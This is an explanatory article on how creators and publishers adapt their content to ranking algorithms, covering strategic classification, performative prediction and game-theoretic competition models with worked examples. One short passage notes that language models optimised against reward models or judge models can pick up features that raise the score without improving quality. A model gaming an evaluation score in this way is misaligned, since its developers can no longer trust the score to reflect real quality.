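# How content producers change what they make in response to ranking algorithms

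## How a ranking becomes an incentive for the people it ranks

Research in economics, computer science and media studies examines what happens to online content when the people who make it know that an algorithm will determine who sees it. Producers make the content, and a platform ranks it and shows it to users, who read, watch or search. Producers may be publishers, such as newspapers, or individual creators. The platform may be a search engine such as Google, a social feed such as TikTok or X, or an AI answer engine, which writes a reply from web pages and cites some of them. The platform's ranker, the algorithm that scores each item, determines the order in which users see the content, or whether they see it at all.

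Most research on recommendation takes the available content as given and looks for the best item for each user. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, argue that this approach is harmful. Creators react to the audience a platform gives them, so its recommendations today affect what content is available to recommend later. Besides sorting content, a ranking rule can therefore change the platform's supply, which is the amount, kind and quality of content that producers make available.

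### What a producer gains from exposure

Exposure is the attention a producer receives because of the ranking, such as views, clicks or citations. Some platforms pay for it directly. YouTube gives creators in its partner programme 55% of the net revenue from advertisements on their videos' pages. For Shorts, its short-video format, YouTube allocates a pool of revenue to creators by share of views and pays each creator 45% of their allocation. More views bring more money under both rules, though not always in proportion. From 1 February 2027, YouTube will share Shorts revenue only with creators who had 10 million qualifying views in the previous 90 days. The next half-million views will then be worth far more to a creator at 9.5 million than to one at 30 million.

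Platform payments are the smaller part of what creators earn. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) cites a projection that US social media creators will get 59% of their 2026 revenue from sponsored content, 24.4% from platform payouts, and 8.2% from affiliate marketing (commission on sales through a creator's links). Sponsors pay for reach, so a platform that pays creators nothing can still influence them by changing the size of their audience.

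Besides money, some creators want a reputation or want their ideas to spread. Chen and colleagues cite Srinivasan's work on Reddit, where anonymous posters responded strongly to attention even though they had little prospect of income or fame. Chen and colleagues' own model represents all these motives with a single payoff, *u*(*X*) − *e*, where *e* is the creator's effort, *X* is the attention received, and *u* increases with *X*. Effort raises quality, and does so faster for more able creators. The ranking rule determines how much attention a given quality brings, so it works for creators roughly as a pay scale does for employees.

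### Repackaging, making something different, entering or leaving

The easiest way for a producer to respond to a new ranking rule is to keep the article or video and change the headline, thumbnail, keywords or opening seconds.

Making different content costs more than repackaging it. A newspaper might move reporters from the local courts to celebrity news, or spend longer on each story. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) mentions low-budget films that cater to the specific audiences personalised recommendation can reach, and musicians who altered the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's algorithm and payment rules. The musicians' changes are partly repackaging and partly making a different product, as real responses often are.

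Producers can also enter or leave. *Content Prompting* (2023) describes an earlier model, by Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, in which producers choose only whether to make their content available. Boutilier and colleagues show why this matters to users with a small example. Two creators serve eight users, and the platform shows each user the closer match, which gives one creator five users and the other three. A creator with fewer than four users quits, so the smaller creator leaves and its three users are left with content that suits them badly. The platform could have prevented this by sending the smaller creator one user who was nearly indifferent between the two. That user would have been slightly worse off, but the smaller creator's three users would have kept the content they wanted. A ranker that picks the best match for each user separately never makes this kind of assignment.

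### A worked example with three producers

The same kind of loss can occur when nobody quits the platform. Suppose three producers each choose one of two topics. Topic A has 60 readers and topic B has 40, and each topic's readers split equally among the producers who cover it. Two producers choose A and get 30 readers each, and the third chooses B and gets all 40.

No producer would gain by switching. A producer who left A for B would split 40 readers with the producer there and get 20, down from 30. If the B producer joined the other two on A, they would get a third of 60 readers, which is 20, down from 40. Economists call this an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no producer can gain by changing only their own.

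Now the platform changes its feed and sends half of B's readers to A. Topic A has 80 readers and topic B has 20.

| Stage | Each producer on A | Producer on B | Readers who find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| New feed, producers stay put | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| New feed, after producers respond | 26⅔ (three producers) | none | 20 |

If the stock of content were fixed, the middle row would be the final outcome. The B producer would have lost readers to the other two, but all 100 readers would still have something to read. However, a third of 80 is more than 20, so the B producer switches to A, and the 20 readers who still want B find nothing. No producer wants to switch back, since a producer alone on B would get only 20 readers. The producers are also worse off as a group, with 80 readers between them instead of the original 100, and even the two who made A all along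 have fewer than at the start.

The effect depends on how many readers the platform moves. If it moves *x* readers from B to A, the B producer stays as long as 40 − *x* is at least (60 + *x*)/3, which is true when *x* is no more than 15. Up to that point the platform only shifts readers between topics, but if it moves any more, the producer leaves and topic B disappears. A platform that saw no harm from a small diversion could easily be misled about the effect of a larger one.

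Each producer in this example sticks to one topic, so the outcome is an equilibrium in pure strategies. In a mixed strategy, a producer chooses at random with fixed probabilities. The original feed has an equilibrium in which all three producers choose A with a probability of about 0.68, and each expects about 28.5 readers from either topic. About 31% of the time, all three choose A and B's readers get nothing. Models of content markets often have mixed equilibria, which can naturally be read as a spread of different content across many producers, without any of them actually choosing at random.

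The size of the loss depends on how a model defines user welfare, the total benefit users get from the content they are shown. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026), for instance, uses the expected quality of the recommended item. In the three-producer example, the number of readers who find something to read falls from 100 to 80. If the diverted readers would still have preferred B, the number of readers who get their preferred topic falls from 100 to 60.

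### Match scores and engagement metrics

Early models gave producers a fixed list of topics, as the example does. *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2024) recounts that more recent models place content in a continuous space. Each user and each item is a vector, a list of numbers, and the ranker computes a match score from the two. A common score is the dot product, which multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose the first entry stands for cooking and the second for politics. A user with vector (3, 1) cares mostly about cooking. For that user, a cooking video at (2, 0) scores 3×2 + 1×0 = 6, while a mainly political video at (1, 4) scores 3×1 + 1×4 = 7 and ranks higher.

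Jagadeesan and colleagues interpret the direction of an item's vector as its genre and the vector's length as its quality. A producer can win a user by turning the vector towards that user's taste, possibly away from someone else's, or by making it longer, which raises the score for every user but costs more to produce. Treating length as quality is an assumption, however. If a misleading title also raises the score, a longer vector could reflect a more misleading title instead of a better item.

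Live platforms mostly estimate a match from user behaviour, such as clicks, watch time or shares. An engagement metric is a measure of this behaviour that a ranker is designed to maximise. According to *Bonsai* (2025), most social media platforms train models to predict whether a user will interact with a post and rank mainly on those predictions, although some have begun to also use survey answers, such as whether a post was worth the user's time.

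X, formerly Twitter, is unusually open about how it ranks posts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes its score as a weighted sum, *S* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …, where each *p* is the predicted probability of one action by the user and each *w* is the weight X gives that action. In the 2023 version, a reply had a weight of 13.5 and a like 0.5, so a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. The weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5, ten times the weight of a like. The largest positive weight listed that month in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) was about 20, for copying a post's link. At those weights, a 1% chance that a user will copy the link adds about as much to a post's score as a 40% chance of a like.

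Producers took notice quickly. Hutchinson presented the numbers as guidance on what to post, and by the end of the month *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) was explaining to musicians what native video, reply loops and link penalties meant for promoting their work. Few ranking rules are this visible, and even X's disclosure was incomplete. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found 13 places where the ranking code released in 2025 depended on models, services, lists or settings that the company had left out. Most producers see little more than their own results, which are hard to interpret. A creator with a small audience may be covering a subject nobody wants, covering it badly, or competing with too many others, and each problem calls for a different remedy. Some producers copy whatever ranks highest, which researchers call herding.

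### Gaming, quality investment and Goodhart's law

A producer can raise a score through quality investment, which is effort that makes the content better for users, or through gaming, which raises the score without improving the content for them. Early on, for example, YouTube used click-through rate, the share of people who click on a video they are offered. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), that metric rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, and one explanation for the company's move to watch time is that viewers tend to finish videos they find worthwhile. It is still unresolved whether watch time tracks satisfaction better or just favours videos that hold people's attention and leave them with regrets.

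This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. Clicks may have been a fair sign of interest while producers wrote titles for other reasons, but once clicks brought exposure, producers changed their titles and clicks became a weaker sign of interest. *After One-Click Video* (2026) uses a toy model to explore an extreme case, in which a video platform tests each new item on a small audience. If the amount of new content triples and everything added is mass-produced to just pass the test, good videos make up only about 7% of the top recommendation pool. This figure follows from the model's assumptions and does not describe any actual platform, but it shows how a test that worked on the old supply can fail on the new one.

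Gaming is often hard to distinguish from investment in quality. A question at the end of a post may start a useful discussion or merely collect replies, and the score is the same either way. To tell the two apart, researchers need a measure of benefit to users that is separate from the score.

Similar problems arise with language models, which are programs that can write because they have been trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train them further on feedback from people or other models, who compare or rate the outputs, and adjust the language model to produce more of what scored well. Often they first train a reward model to predict the ratings and use its scores in place of new human judgements. Reward models and language models used as judges are both evaluation models, meaning models that score content in place of a human. Text optimised against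 such a score can improve, or it can pick up features that happen to raise the score.

### Kinds of evidence

Much of the evidence about ranking concerns sorting alone. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) used a browser extension to re-rank participants' feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X and recorded how long they stayed. In aggregate, the new rankings reduced active time on Facebook and Reddit and increased it on X. These results are good evidence of how users react to a different order but provide little evidence about supply, because producers have no reason to change their work when the ranking changes only for the participants in an experiment. Simulations on old data have the same limit. Li and Gao propose a scoring rule for X that holds back posts unlikely to draw replies or quotes, and in their simulation it reduces the exposure of low-credibility sources. But the simulated posts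 date from 2024, when X used its earlier rule, so the result doesn't show whether posters would start writing to attract replies. In the three-producer example, a study of this kind would stop at the middle row of the table.

To study supply, researchers must let producers respond or at least model their response. Mathematical models can establish what follows if producers pursue a stated goal under a stated rule, but they don't test whether real producers behave that way. They are also the easiest way to compare rules that no platform has tried. Controlled competitions, in which students or language models rewrite documents to climb a ranking, show how participants adapt when the experimenter knows the exact rule, though the stakes are usually small and the time short.

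Studies of live platforms observe people whose income or reputation is at stake. Researchers can compare what newspapers published before and after Facebook changed its feed, for example, but other things also changed in those years. Randomly assigning extra attention or payment to individual creators gives a cleaner estimate of cause and effect, but it doesn't measure what happens when all producers respond at once, as they did when they emptied topic B.

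Tests that optimise AI-written text against a ranker or evaluation model measure how far a score can rise and whether quality rises with it. They show what a determined producer could do, which may be well beyond what most producers do. Surveys of search results and feeds record what users now encounter. They are the most direct evidence of what content is being supplied, but on their own they can rarely separate the effect of the ranking rule from the effect of cheaper production.

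## Strategic classification: responding to a published rule

Strategic classification is the study of decision rules applied to people who can change their observed features to get a better decision. Most of its examples concern loans, school admissions and spam, but it describes the simplest version of a content producer's problem, in which one person faces one known rule and spends money or effort to change what the rule measures.

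Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, begin with a school admissions board. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so the number of books looks like a useful thing for the board to count. But books are cheap, and parents who know about the rule can fill an attic with books nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues turn this into a game:

1. The decision-maker publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features.
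2. Each person, knowing the rule, decides whether to change their features, and pays a cost that depends on the change.
3. The decision-maker applies the rule to the changed features.
4. The decision counts as correct if it matches what the person deserved on their original features.

The decision-maker commits to a rule first, so they can work out how people would respond to each possible rule and choose the one that does best after those responses. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. People change their features when the benefit of being accepted outweighs the effort and expense of changing. It matters for content that, in this model, no change makes a person more deserving, so every response is gaming.

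### A bar of 80 for pages worth 60

Suppose a platform gives each page a score from 0 to 100, with one page at every whole number, and wants to admit those truly worth 60 or more. Admission is worth 1 to a producer, and each extra point costs 0.05 without making the page any better. A producer will therefore pay for up to 20 points, since 20 × 0.05 = 1. (Assume that producers who would only break even still make the change.)

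If the platform sets the bar at 60, the producers of pages worth 40 to 59 will all raise their scores to 60 and get in. To keep them out, the platform has to set the bar at 80, which a page worth 60 can just reach and a page worth 59 cannot. Every decision is now correct, but producers of good pages worth less than 80 have to spend something to get in. The producer of a page worth 60 spends the full 1.0 that admission is worth, and the producer of a page worth 70 spends 0.5. Producers of pages worth 80 or more spend nothing.

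| Bar | True worth of pages admitted | Wrong decisions out of 101 | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 and over | 20 | 0 |
| 70 | 50 and over | 10 | 0.07 |
| 80 | 60 and over | 0 | 0.26 |
| 90 | 70 and over | 10 | 0.57 |

The last column shows the social burden, which Milli, Miller and colleagues define in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) as the average cost to deserving people of doing what it takes to be accepted, whether or not they would choose to do it. They prove that the table's pattern holds generally if features that indicate a better outcome cost more to reach. As the bar rises, accuracy improves up to a point and then falls, while the burden never falls. Any gain in accuracy over the naive bar of 60 therefore brings a higher burden. A bar of 90 is worse than 80 on both measures, but between 60 and 80 the platform must choose between higher accuracy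 and a lower burden. Milli and colleagues point out that earlier work mostly considered only the two ends of that range.

The burden can also be uneven. Suppose each point costs some producers 0.10, perhaps because they don't know the usual tricks. They will add at most 10 points, so at a bar of 80 their pages worth 60 to 69 stay out while equally good pages from other producers get in. Their burden is 0.51, twice that of the others. Milli and colleagues prove that when one group's costs are a fixed multiple of another's, raising the bar can widen this gap but never narrow it. One of their examples is a social media company that classifies some accounts as influencers, where wealthy people can buy followers.

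Moving the threshold is enough in this example because gaining a point costs the same wherever a producer starts. Hardt and colleagues show that this also works for a wider class of costs, which they call separable. Each set of features has its own cost, and changing from one set to another costs the difference. The best rule then ranks people by that cost and sets a threshold, and an algorithm can find a nearly optimal threshold from labelled examples. They tested the approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of what spammers lose by altering their messages. It beat a standard classifier even when the estimate was inaccurate and there was only a little gaming. With arbitrary costs, however, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*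 (2026) shows that it is also hard to find a rule that no small change would improve.

### When a rule can produce better work

Platforms usually want producers to respond to a rule by improving their content. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, work out when a rule can achieve this. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several activities. The evaluator sees only the features this effort produces, and one activity may raise several features.

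Their main example is a class with a test and homework. Studying raises both marks, whereas cheating raises only the test mark and copying answers raises only the homework mark. A feed can have the same structure. Suppose an hour of research raises a video's watch time by 2 units and its shares by 2, an hour of padding raises watch time by 3, and an hour of begging for shares raises shares by 3. If the platform ranks on watch time alone, the creator pads, because padding raises it fastest. If the platform adds the two features with equal weight, an hour of research adds 4 to the video's score and an hour of either kind of gaming adds 3. Research still adds the most as long as each weight is less than twice the other.

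If gaming yields 5 instead of 3, the creator can match an hour of research with 24 minutes of padding and 24 minutes of begging, leaving 12 minutes to push both features higher. Neither a change of weights nor any other rule that rewards higher features can then make research the better choice. The improvement condition is that no mix of other activities raises every feature by at least as much as the desired activity does for less effort. It held when gaming yielded 3, because matching an hour of research took 80 minutes. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a rule can induce the desired activity exactly when this condition holds, and that a weighted sum of the features is then always enough.

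If a platform can't find weights that work, it may therefore need a different feature, one that rises with good work but not with gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention review sites such as Yelp, where a restaurant can pay for good reviews and check-ins but can also get more of both by improving. To use the condition, the platform has to know how each activity affects each feature. In *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata (2025) reports a result by Miller and colleagues that designing a rule to reward improvement and discourage gaming is equivalent to working out cause and effect. For example, a platform may find that people who watch longer videos are more satisfied without knowing whether lengthening a video would make viewers more satisfied.

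Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that people always want a higher score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to pass-or-fail rules, more general costs, and people who don't fully understand the rule or how their effort affects their features.

### Retraining on data the rule has changed

Platforms usually retrain their rankers on recent data, which the earlier rankers helped to produce. Performative prediction is the study of predictions that influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. In *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace its use in machine learning to a framework that Perdomo and colleagues proposed in 2020. Ordinary machine learning assumes a fixed distribution of data, but in performative prediction each model θ has its own distribution, *D*(θ), of the data that would result from using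 it.

A model is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data it has produced. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error once people had responded to that other model. The 101 pages show how the two can differ. Suppose the platform starts with a bar of 60 and learns after each round which pages were good. In the first round, 21 pages have a score of exactly 60 and 20 of them are bad, so the platform raises the bar to 61. Producers who can still reach the bar raise their scores to meet it, and the platform keeps raising it a point at a time until it gets to 70. Of the 21 pages now at exactly 70, 10 are bad and 11 are good, so rejecting them all would cause more mistakes than it prevented. No other bar would make fewer mistakes on the platform's current data, but a bar of 80 would eliminate all 10 remaining mistakes once producers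 had responded to it.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where ε is how far the data shift when the model changes, γ is how sharply the loss curves as the model's parameters change, and β is how sensitive the loss's gradient is to the data. The condition holds when people's responses are mild enough for retraining to catch up with them. A count of pass-or-fail mistakes is not smooth enough to meet the theorem's conditions, and in the example every bar from 70 to 80 is stable. Even in a smooth problem, a stable model may not be a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which stable models can be arbitrarily worse than the best one.

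### From passing a bar to beating rivals

Unlike a fixed threshold, which any number of pages can meet, a search ranking has only one first place. *Strategic Ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) models a school with a fixed number of places, where an applicant's chance of admission depends on their rank after everyone has made an effort.

If every producer in the earlier example added 20 points, the order of the pages would stay the same and each producer would have spent 1.0 without gaining anything. In Liu and colleagues' model, applicants don't all make the same effort, but in every equilibrium they still get the reward that their original rank would have earned them. An applicant's score is the product of skill and a function of effort, and everyone has the same cost of effort. More skilled applicants can therefore reach any given score with less effort, so less skilled applicants never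 gain by overtaking them.

Winners have to spend enough to score just above the point where the best of the losers would find it worthwhile to overtake them. Suppose the platform drops its bar and admits the 41 highest-scoring pages. The producer of the page worth 59 would spend up to 1.0 to reach 79, so by this logic the winners need about 80. Competition therefore produces roughly the bar that the platform previously had to set, with the same costs.

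The school can reduce those costs by making the reward coarser, so that a larger group of applicants all have the same chance of a place. Liu and colleagues illustrate their results with a case in which skill is twice an applicant's rank (from 0 to 1), the score is skill times the square root of effort, and the cost is effort squared. With places for 20% of applicants, their formulas give:

| Admission rule | Mean score of those admitted | Mean score of all applicants | Mean cost of effort |
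|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20% all get in | 1.60 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Top 40% each have a 50% chance | 1.01 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Everyone has a 20% chance | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The places are worth 0.20 per applicant on average, so under strict selection applicants use up about two-thirds of that value competing for them. Applicants as a group would do best with a pure lottery, in which nobody makes any effort because, in the model, effort benefits applicants only by improving their chance of a place. The school, which cares only about the people it admits, prefers strict selection to any other rule with a single cutoff. If everyone's score matters, some randomness is best. Liu and colleagues also find that when a few applicants are much more skilled than the rest, the school can do better with three levels of reward than with strict selection.

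Randomness also helps applicants who get less from the same effort because of where they grew up or went to school. It narrows the welfare gap between them and equally skilled applicants from better surroundings, and in many cases raises their share of the places.

On a feed, a coarser reward might give every item in a wide top tier the same chance of a slot, instead of giving most of the exposure to a few. Whether this is a good idea depends on what producers' effort achieves. Liu and colleagues treat a higher score as a real benefit to the school and to society. If producers raise their scores by gaming, strict ranking still identifies the most skilled, but the extra effort it prompts from producers is wasted.

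### Hidden rules, changing tastes and rivals

Podimata writes that the field still needs a concrete domain to apply its theory to, and discusses recommendation as a possible one. But content differs from the standard model in several ways, starting with how much producers know about the ranking rule. Even X, which publishes much of its ranking code, withholds parts of it. Hiding the rule altogether doesn't reliably prevent gaming, because outsiders can often work it out from the decisions, as Hardt and colleagues note. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders.

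Podimata describes work by Ghalme and colleagues on the price of opacity, which is the difference in prediction error between a hidden rule and a published one. It can be positive or negative, as the 101 pages show. Suppose producers think there is a 60% chance that the bar is 70 and a 40% chance that it is 80. Reaching 70 is then worth only 0.6 to them, so they will add at most 12 points to get there. If the bar is 70, the platform admits pages worth 58 or more and makes 2 mistakes, compared with 10 under a published bar. However, going from 70 to 80 takes effort worth 0.5 and adds only 0.4 to the expected value, so producers who have climbed to 70 stop there. If the bar is 80, the platform turns away 12 good pages that a published bar would have let in.

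Other work examines who learns the rule and how much they learn. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) models people who see a noisy signal of the rule and studies how the amount of information released affects disparities between groups. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) examines disclosure when people arrive one at a time. In models by Bechavod and colleagues, which Podimata also covers, people learn from their peers' experience, so some groups end up knowing more than others. Milli and colleagues mention a similar case among producers, in which self-published romance authors traded tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's book recommendations.

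It is also risky to assume that people respond perfectly to what they know. Podimata reports that Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt showed in 2021 that standard methods are brittle when people depart from the exact best response. If a platform set its bar at 80 because it expected every producer to raise their page's score by 20 points, it would reject many good pages whose producers never tried to raise their scores.

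Strategic classification also assumes that what a person deserves is settled before the decision-maker chooses a rule. But a video's worth depends on its viewers, and the ranker can change their behaviour. When a platform predicts that someone will like a video and therefore shows it prominently, that person becomes more likely to watch it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which is predicting current behaviour better, from steering, which is moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Both reduce a ranker's error, so a lower error doesn't show that users are getting more of what they would otherwise have wanted. Users can act strategically too. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) studies people who adjust what they watch and like to shape their future recommendations. A creator who follows those signals may be responding to users' theories about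 the algorithm as well as to their interests.

The standard model assumes that one person's actions don't affect another's, so competition between creators is the hardest feature of content markets to fit into it. *Strategic Classification With Externalities* (2024) relaxes the assumption for people facing the same classifier. In *Online Learning in a Creator Economy* (2023), Zhu, Karimireddy and colleagues point out that a creator's payoff depends on what other creators make, but they avoid the complication by assuming that each creator's content is a fixed function of the contract the platform offers.

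Strategic ranking does include rivals, but they compete on a single scale, so a producer can only try to rank higher or give up. In the earlier two-topic example, the producer on topic B instead switched to topic A when the readers moved. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) examines a similar choice among developers of language models, whose products all compete on the same public rankings. It studies how differences in the developers' production methods determine whether those products become more alike or more specialised. Answering that question for content requires a model in which producers choose what to make as well as how hard to work on it, as they do in multi-producer content games.

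## Models of competition: which kinds of content get made

Search engines traditionally follow the probability ranking principle, ordering documents by how likely each is to be relevant to the query. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that this order is best under certain assumptions and can fail without them. The main difficulty Robertson saw was that the principle considers each document independently of the others. The proof also requires every probability to be correct, which never happens in practice (Stanford NLP Group, *The 1/0 loss case*). These problems exist even when the documents are fixed, and a different one arises when publishers rewrite their pages in response to the ranking.

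### When the most relevant page should not always come first

*A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) begins with two equally skilled publishers who each write one page on one topic. Users read only the top result, and a publisher's reward is the share of all queries for which its page comes first. Suppose two-thirds of queries are about topic A and one-third are about topic B. If both publishers write about A, each comes first for half of the A queries, which is a third of all queries. A publisher that switched to B would also come first for a third of all queries, so neither gains by switching, and the queries about B go unanswered.

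If the publishers had covered different topics, every query would have had an answer. The price of anarchy is the best possible total welfare divided by the total in the worst equilibrium, so here it is 1 ÷ (2/3) = 1.5. However, no other ranker could do better in this game, because a page on B can earn at most the third of queries that are about B, and a publisher already earns that much by sharing A.

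The principle stops being optimal when a page can cover both topics. Suppose a mixed page is worth 0.9 to a reader, a page devoted to their topic is worth 1, and the publisher's payoff falls in proportion. Under the principle, a page devoted to A always outranks a mixed page on queries about A. A publisher who switched to a mixed page would win only the B queries and earn 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, so both publishers still write about A.

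Ben Basat and colleagues instead propose putting the mixed page first on a randomly chosen share of A queries, which their formula sets at 29% with these numbers. The mixed page and the competing page on A then earn 0.47 each. Two publishers who both wrote about A would still get only 1/3 each, so one of them now gains by switching to a mixed page. Readers interested in A get 0.97 on average instead of 1, while readers interested in B get 0.9 instead of nothing, and total welfare rises from 0.67 to 0.95. In another equilibrium, both publishers choose at random and total welfare is 0.91. If readers get 1/3 or less from mixed pages, no ranker can improve on the original result for this split of queries.

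Differences in skill can cause a larger loss. Suppose one publisher is excellent on both topics and slightly better on A, while the other is nearly as good on A but bad on B. The versatile publisher writes about A, which leaves the specialist with nothing useful to write, and welfare is about half what it could be. Ben Basat and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy can get arbitrarily close to 2 but never exceeds it. With two publishers, the limit falls to 1.683 if a coin toss decides which page ranks first whenever two pages on a topic are close in quality. In the example, the specialist would then compete for A, and the versatile publisher would do better to move to B.

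None of these publishers deceives anyone. Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022) point out in *Competitive Search* that publishers' incentives have consequences well beyond the need to fight spam.

### A ranking that never settles

An equilibrium in which each producer makes one definite item may not exist. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Recommendation Systems with Strategic Content Providers*, show this with an example of two producers, three users and three possible items. The numbers below fit their example and give the satisfaction each user would get from each item.

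| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Item 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each producer makes one item and wants as many users as possible to see it. If the platform shows everyone their best match, item 2 beats item 1 by two users to one, item 3 beats item 2, and item 1 beats item 3. As in rock-paper-scissors, the losing producer can switch to the item that beats the rival's. If both make the same item, either can gain by switching.

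Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz prove that no fair ranker that always shows something can guarantee a stable outcome, so the problem isn't specific to showing the best match. Fairness here includes never showing a user a worthless item, treating equally satisfying items equally, and showing the most satisfying item more often than any other. In the example, whenever the producers make different items, each has one user who gets nothing from the rival's item, so who wins depends on what the remaining user is shown. The game is stable only if the ranker shows that user both items equally often, however much they prefer one, and this violates the requirement to show the most satisfying item more often.

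Their solution, the Shapley mediator, is a ranker that sometimes shows nothing. It is named after the Shapley value, a standard method for dividing a group's gains according to what each member contributes. For each user, the ranker draws a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses with equal probability among the items whose satisfaction for that user is at least that high. If there are none, it shows nothing. A user whose best item has a satisfaction of 0.5 therefore sees an item only half the time. In the table's example, two producers can expect 1.25 displays each if they make different items, whichever two they choose, and 0.75 each if they make the same item. Once they make different items, neither can gain by switching. More generally, if producers keep making changes that raise their own exposure, they always reach an equilibrium.

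Users lose something when the slot is empty, but they may gain from better content. In another of Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz's examples, one producer chooses between two items and the other has only one.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First producer, narrow item | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| First producer, broad item | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Second producer's item | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Under best-match ranking, the first producer makes the narrow item, because it just beats the rival's for users 2 and 3. The three users get a total of 2.0. The broad item would raise that total to 2.6 but win only user 3. Under the Shapley mediator, the broad item gets 1.6 expected displays and the narrow one gets 0.7, so the producer makes the broad item. Users then get 2.145, up from 2.0. The other 0.455 of the possible 2.6 is lost because some slots are left empty or show second-best matches.

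If an empty slot is worth nothing to users, though, the loss in their welfare has no upper limit under either the mediator or best-match ranking. If they prefer an empty slot to any item, as they might when the items are advertisements, the mediator's price of anarchy for users is at most 4, while that of best-match ranking still has no limit.

### Specialising when quality is expensive

These models give producers a short list of options, whereas Jagadeesan and colleagues let each producer choose any vector *p* without negative entries. The vector's direction represents the item's genre, and its length represents quality. The platform shows each user the item with the highest dot product with that user's preference vector. Making the item costs ‖*p*‖^β, its length raised to the power β, where β is at least 1. Doubling the length doubles the cost when β is 1 and multiplies it by eight when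 β is 3. A producer's profit is the number of users who see the item minus this cost. The cost doesn't depend on how many users see the item, because digital goods are cheap to copy.

This model has no equilibrium in which every producer makes a fixed item. If two producers tie for a user, either can win that user by making a slightly longer item. If there are no ties, a producer with an audience can save money by making a slightly shorter one. Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore study mixed equilibria in which every producer uses the same random strategy. For example, with two producers and one user worth 1, each producer spends an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each spends half the user's value on average and wins half the time, so the average profit is zero.

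Specialisation occurs when the random strategy includes more than one genre. Suppose one user cares only about cooking, with vector (1, 0), and another only about politics, with vector (0, 1). An item at (1, 1) gives both users a value of 1, but its length is √2, so it costs 2^(β/2) to produce. Two specialised items, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), also give each user a value of 1 and cost 2 in total.

| β | Cost of one shared item | Cost of two specialised items | Genres in equilibrium | Profit per producer, with two producers |
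|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 | One | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | One or many | 0 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 2 | Many | 0.33 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | Many | 0.50 |
| 8 | 16 | 2 | Many | 0.75 |

The cheaper option changes at β = 2, which is also where specialisation starts in Jagadeesan and colleagues' theorem. The cost comparison doesn't prove this, because each producer makes only one item and nobody is trying to minimise the total, but the theorem's condition leads to the same inequality. Every item of length 1 has a list of the values it gives the users, with each value raised to the power β. All producers can share a genre in equilibrium if and only if no average of these lists has a higher product of its entries than the best single list.

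For the two perpendicular users, the best single item points halfway between them and gives each a value of 1/√2, which is 2^(−β/2) when raised to the power β. Averaging the two specialised items gives each user 1/2, which is larger than 2^(−β/2) when β is greater than 2.

Producers can more easily please two groups of users when the groups' tastes are closer together. For two equal groups separated by an angle θ, the threshold is 2/(1 − cos θ), which is 2 at 90 degrees, 4 at 60 degrees and about 15 at 30 degrees. It doesn't depend on the number of producers, but it does depend on how costs combine across subjects. The formula assumes that length is ordinary straight-line distance. If cost depended only on an item's largest entry, adding politics to a cooking video would cost nothing extra until the politics entry exceeded the cooking entry, and producers could always share a genre.

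Jagadeesan and colleagues prove, under some smoothness conditions, that equilibria with two equal groups of users have either one genre or infinitely many, so above the threshold the producers don't simply divide into a cooking camp and a politics camp. With two producers and perpendicular users, they find an equilibrium in which items range from pure cooking to pure politics and all have the same length, *r*. Against a rival who follows this equilibrium, an item of length ℓ, up to *r*, wins ℓ²/*r*² users on average, whatever its genre. The producer's profit is therefore ℓ²/*r*² − ℓ^β. When β is above 2, this is highest at ℓ = *r* if *r*^β = 2/β. Each producer then spends 2/β, wins one user on average and keeps 1 − 2/β.

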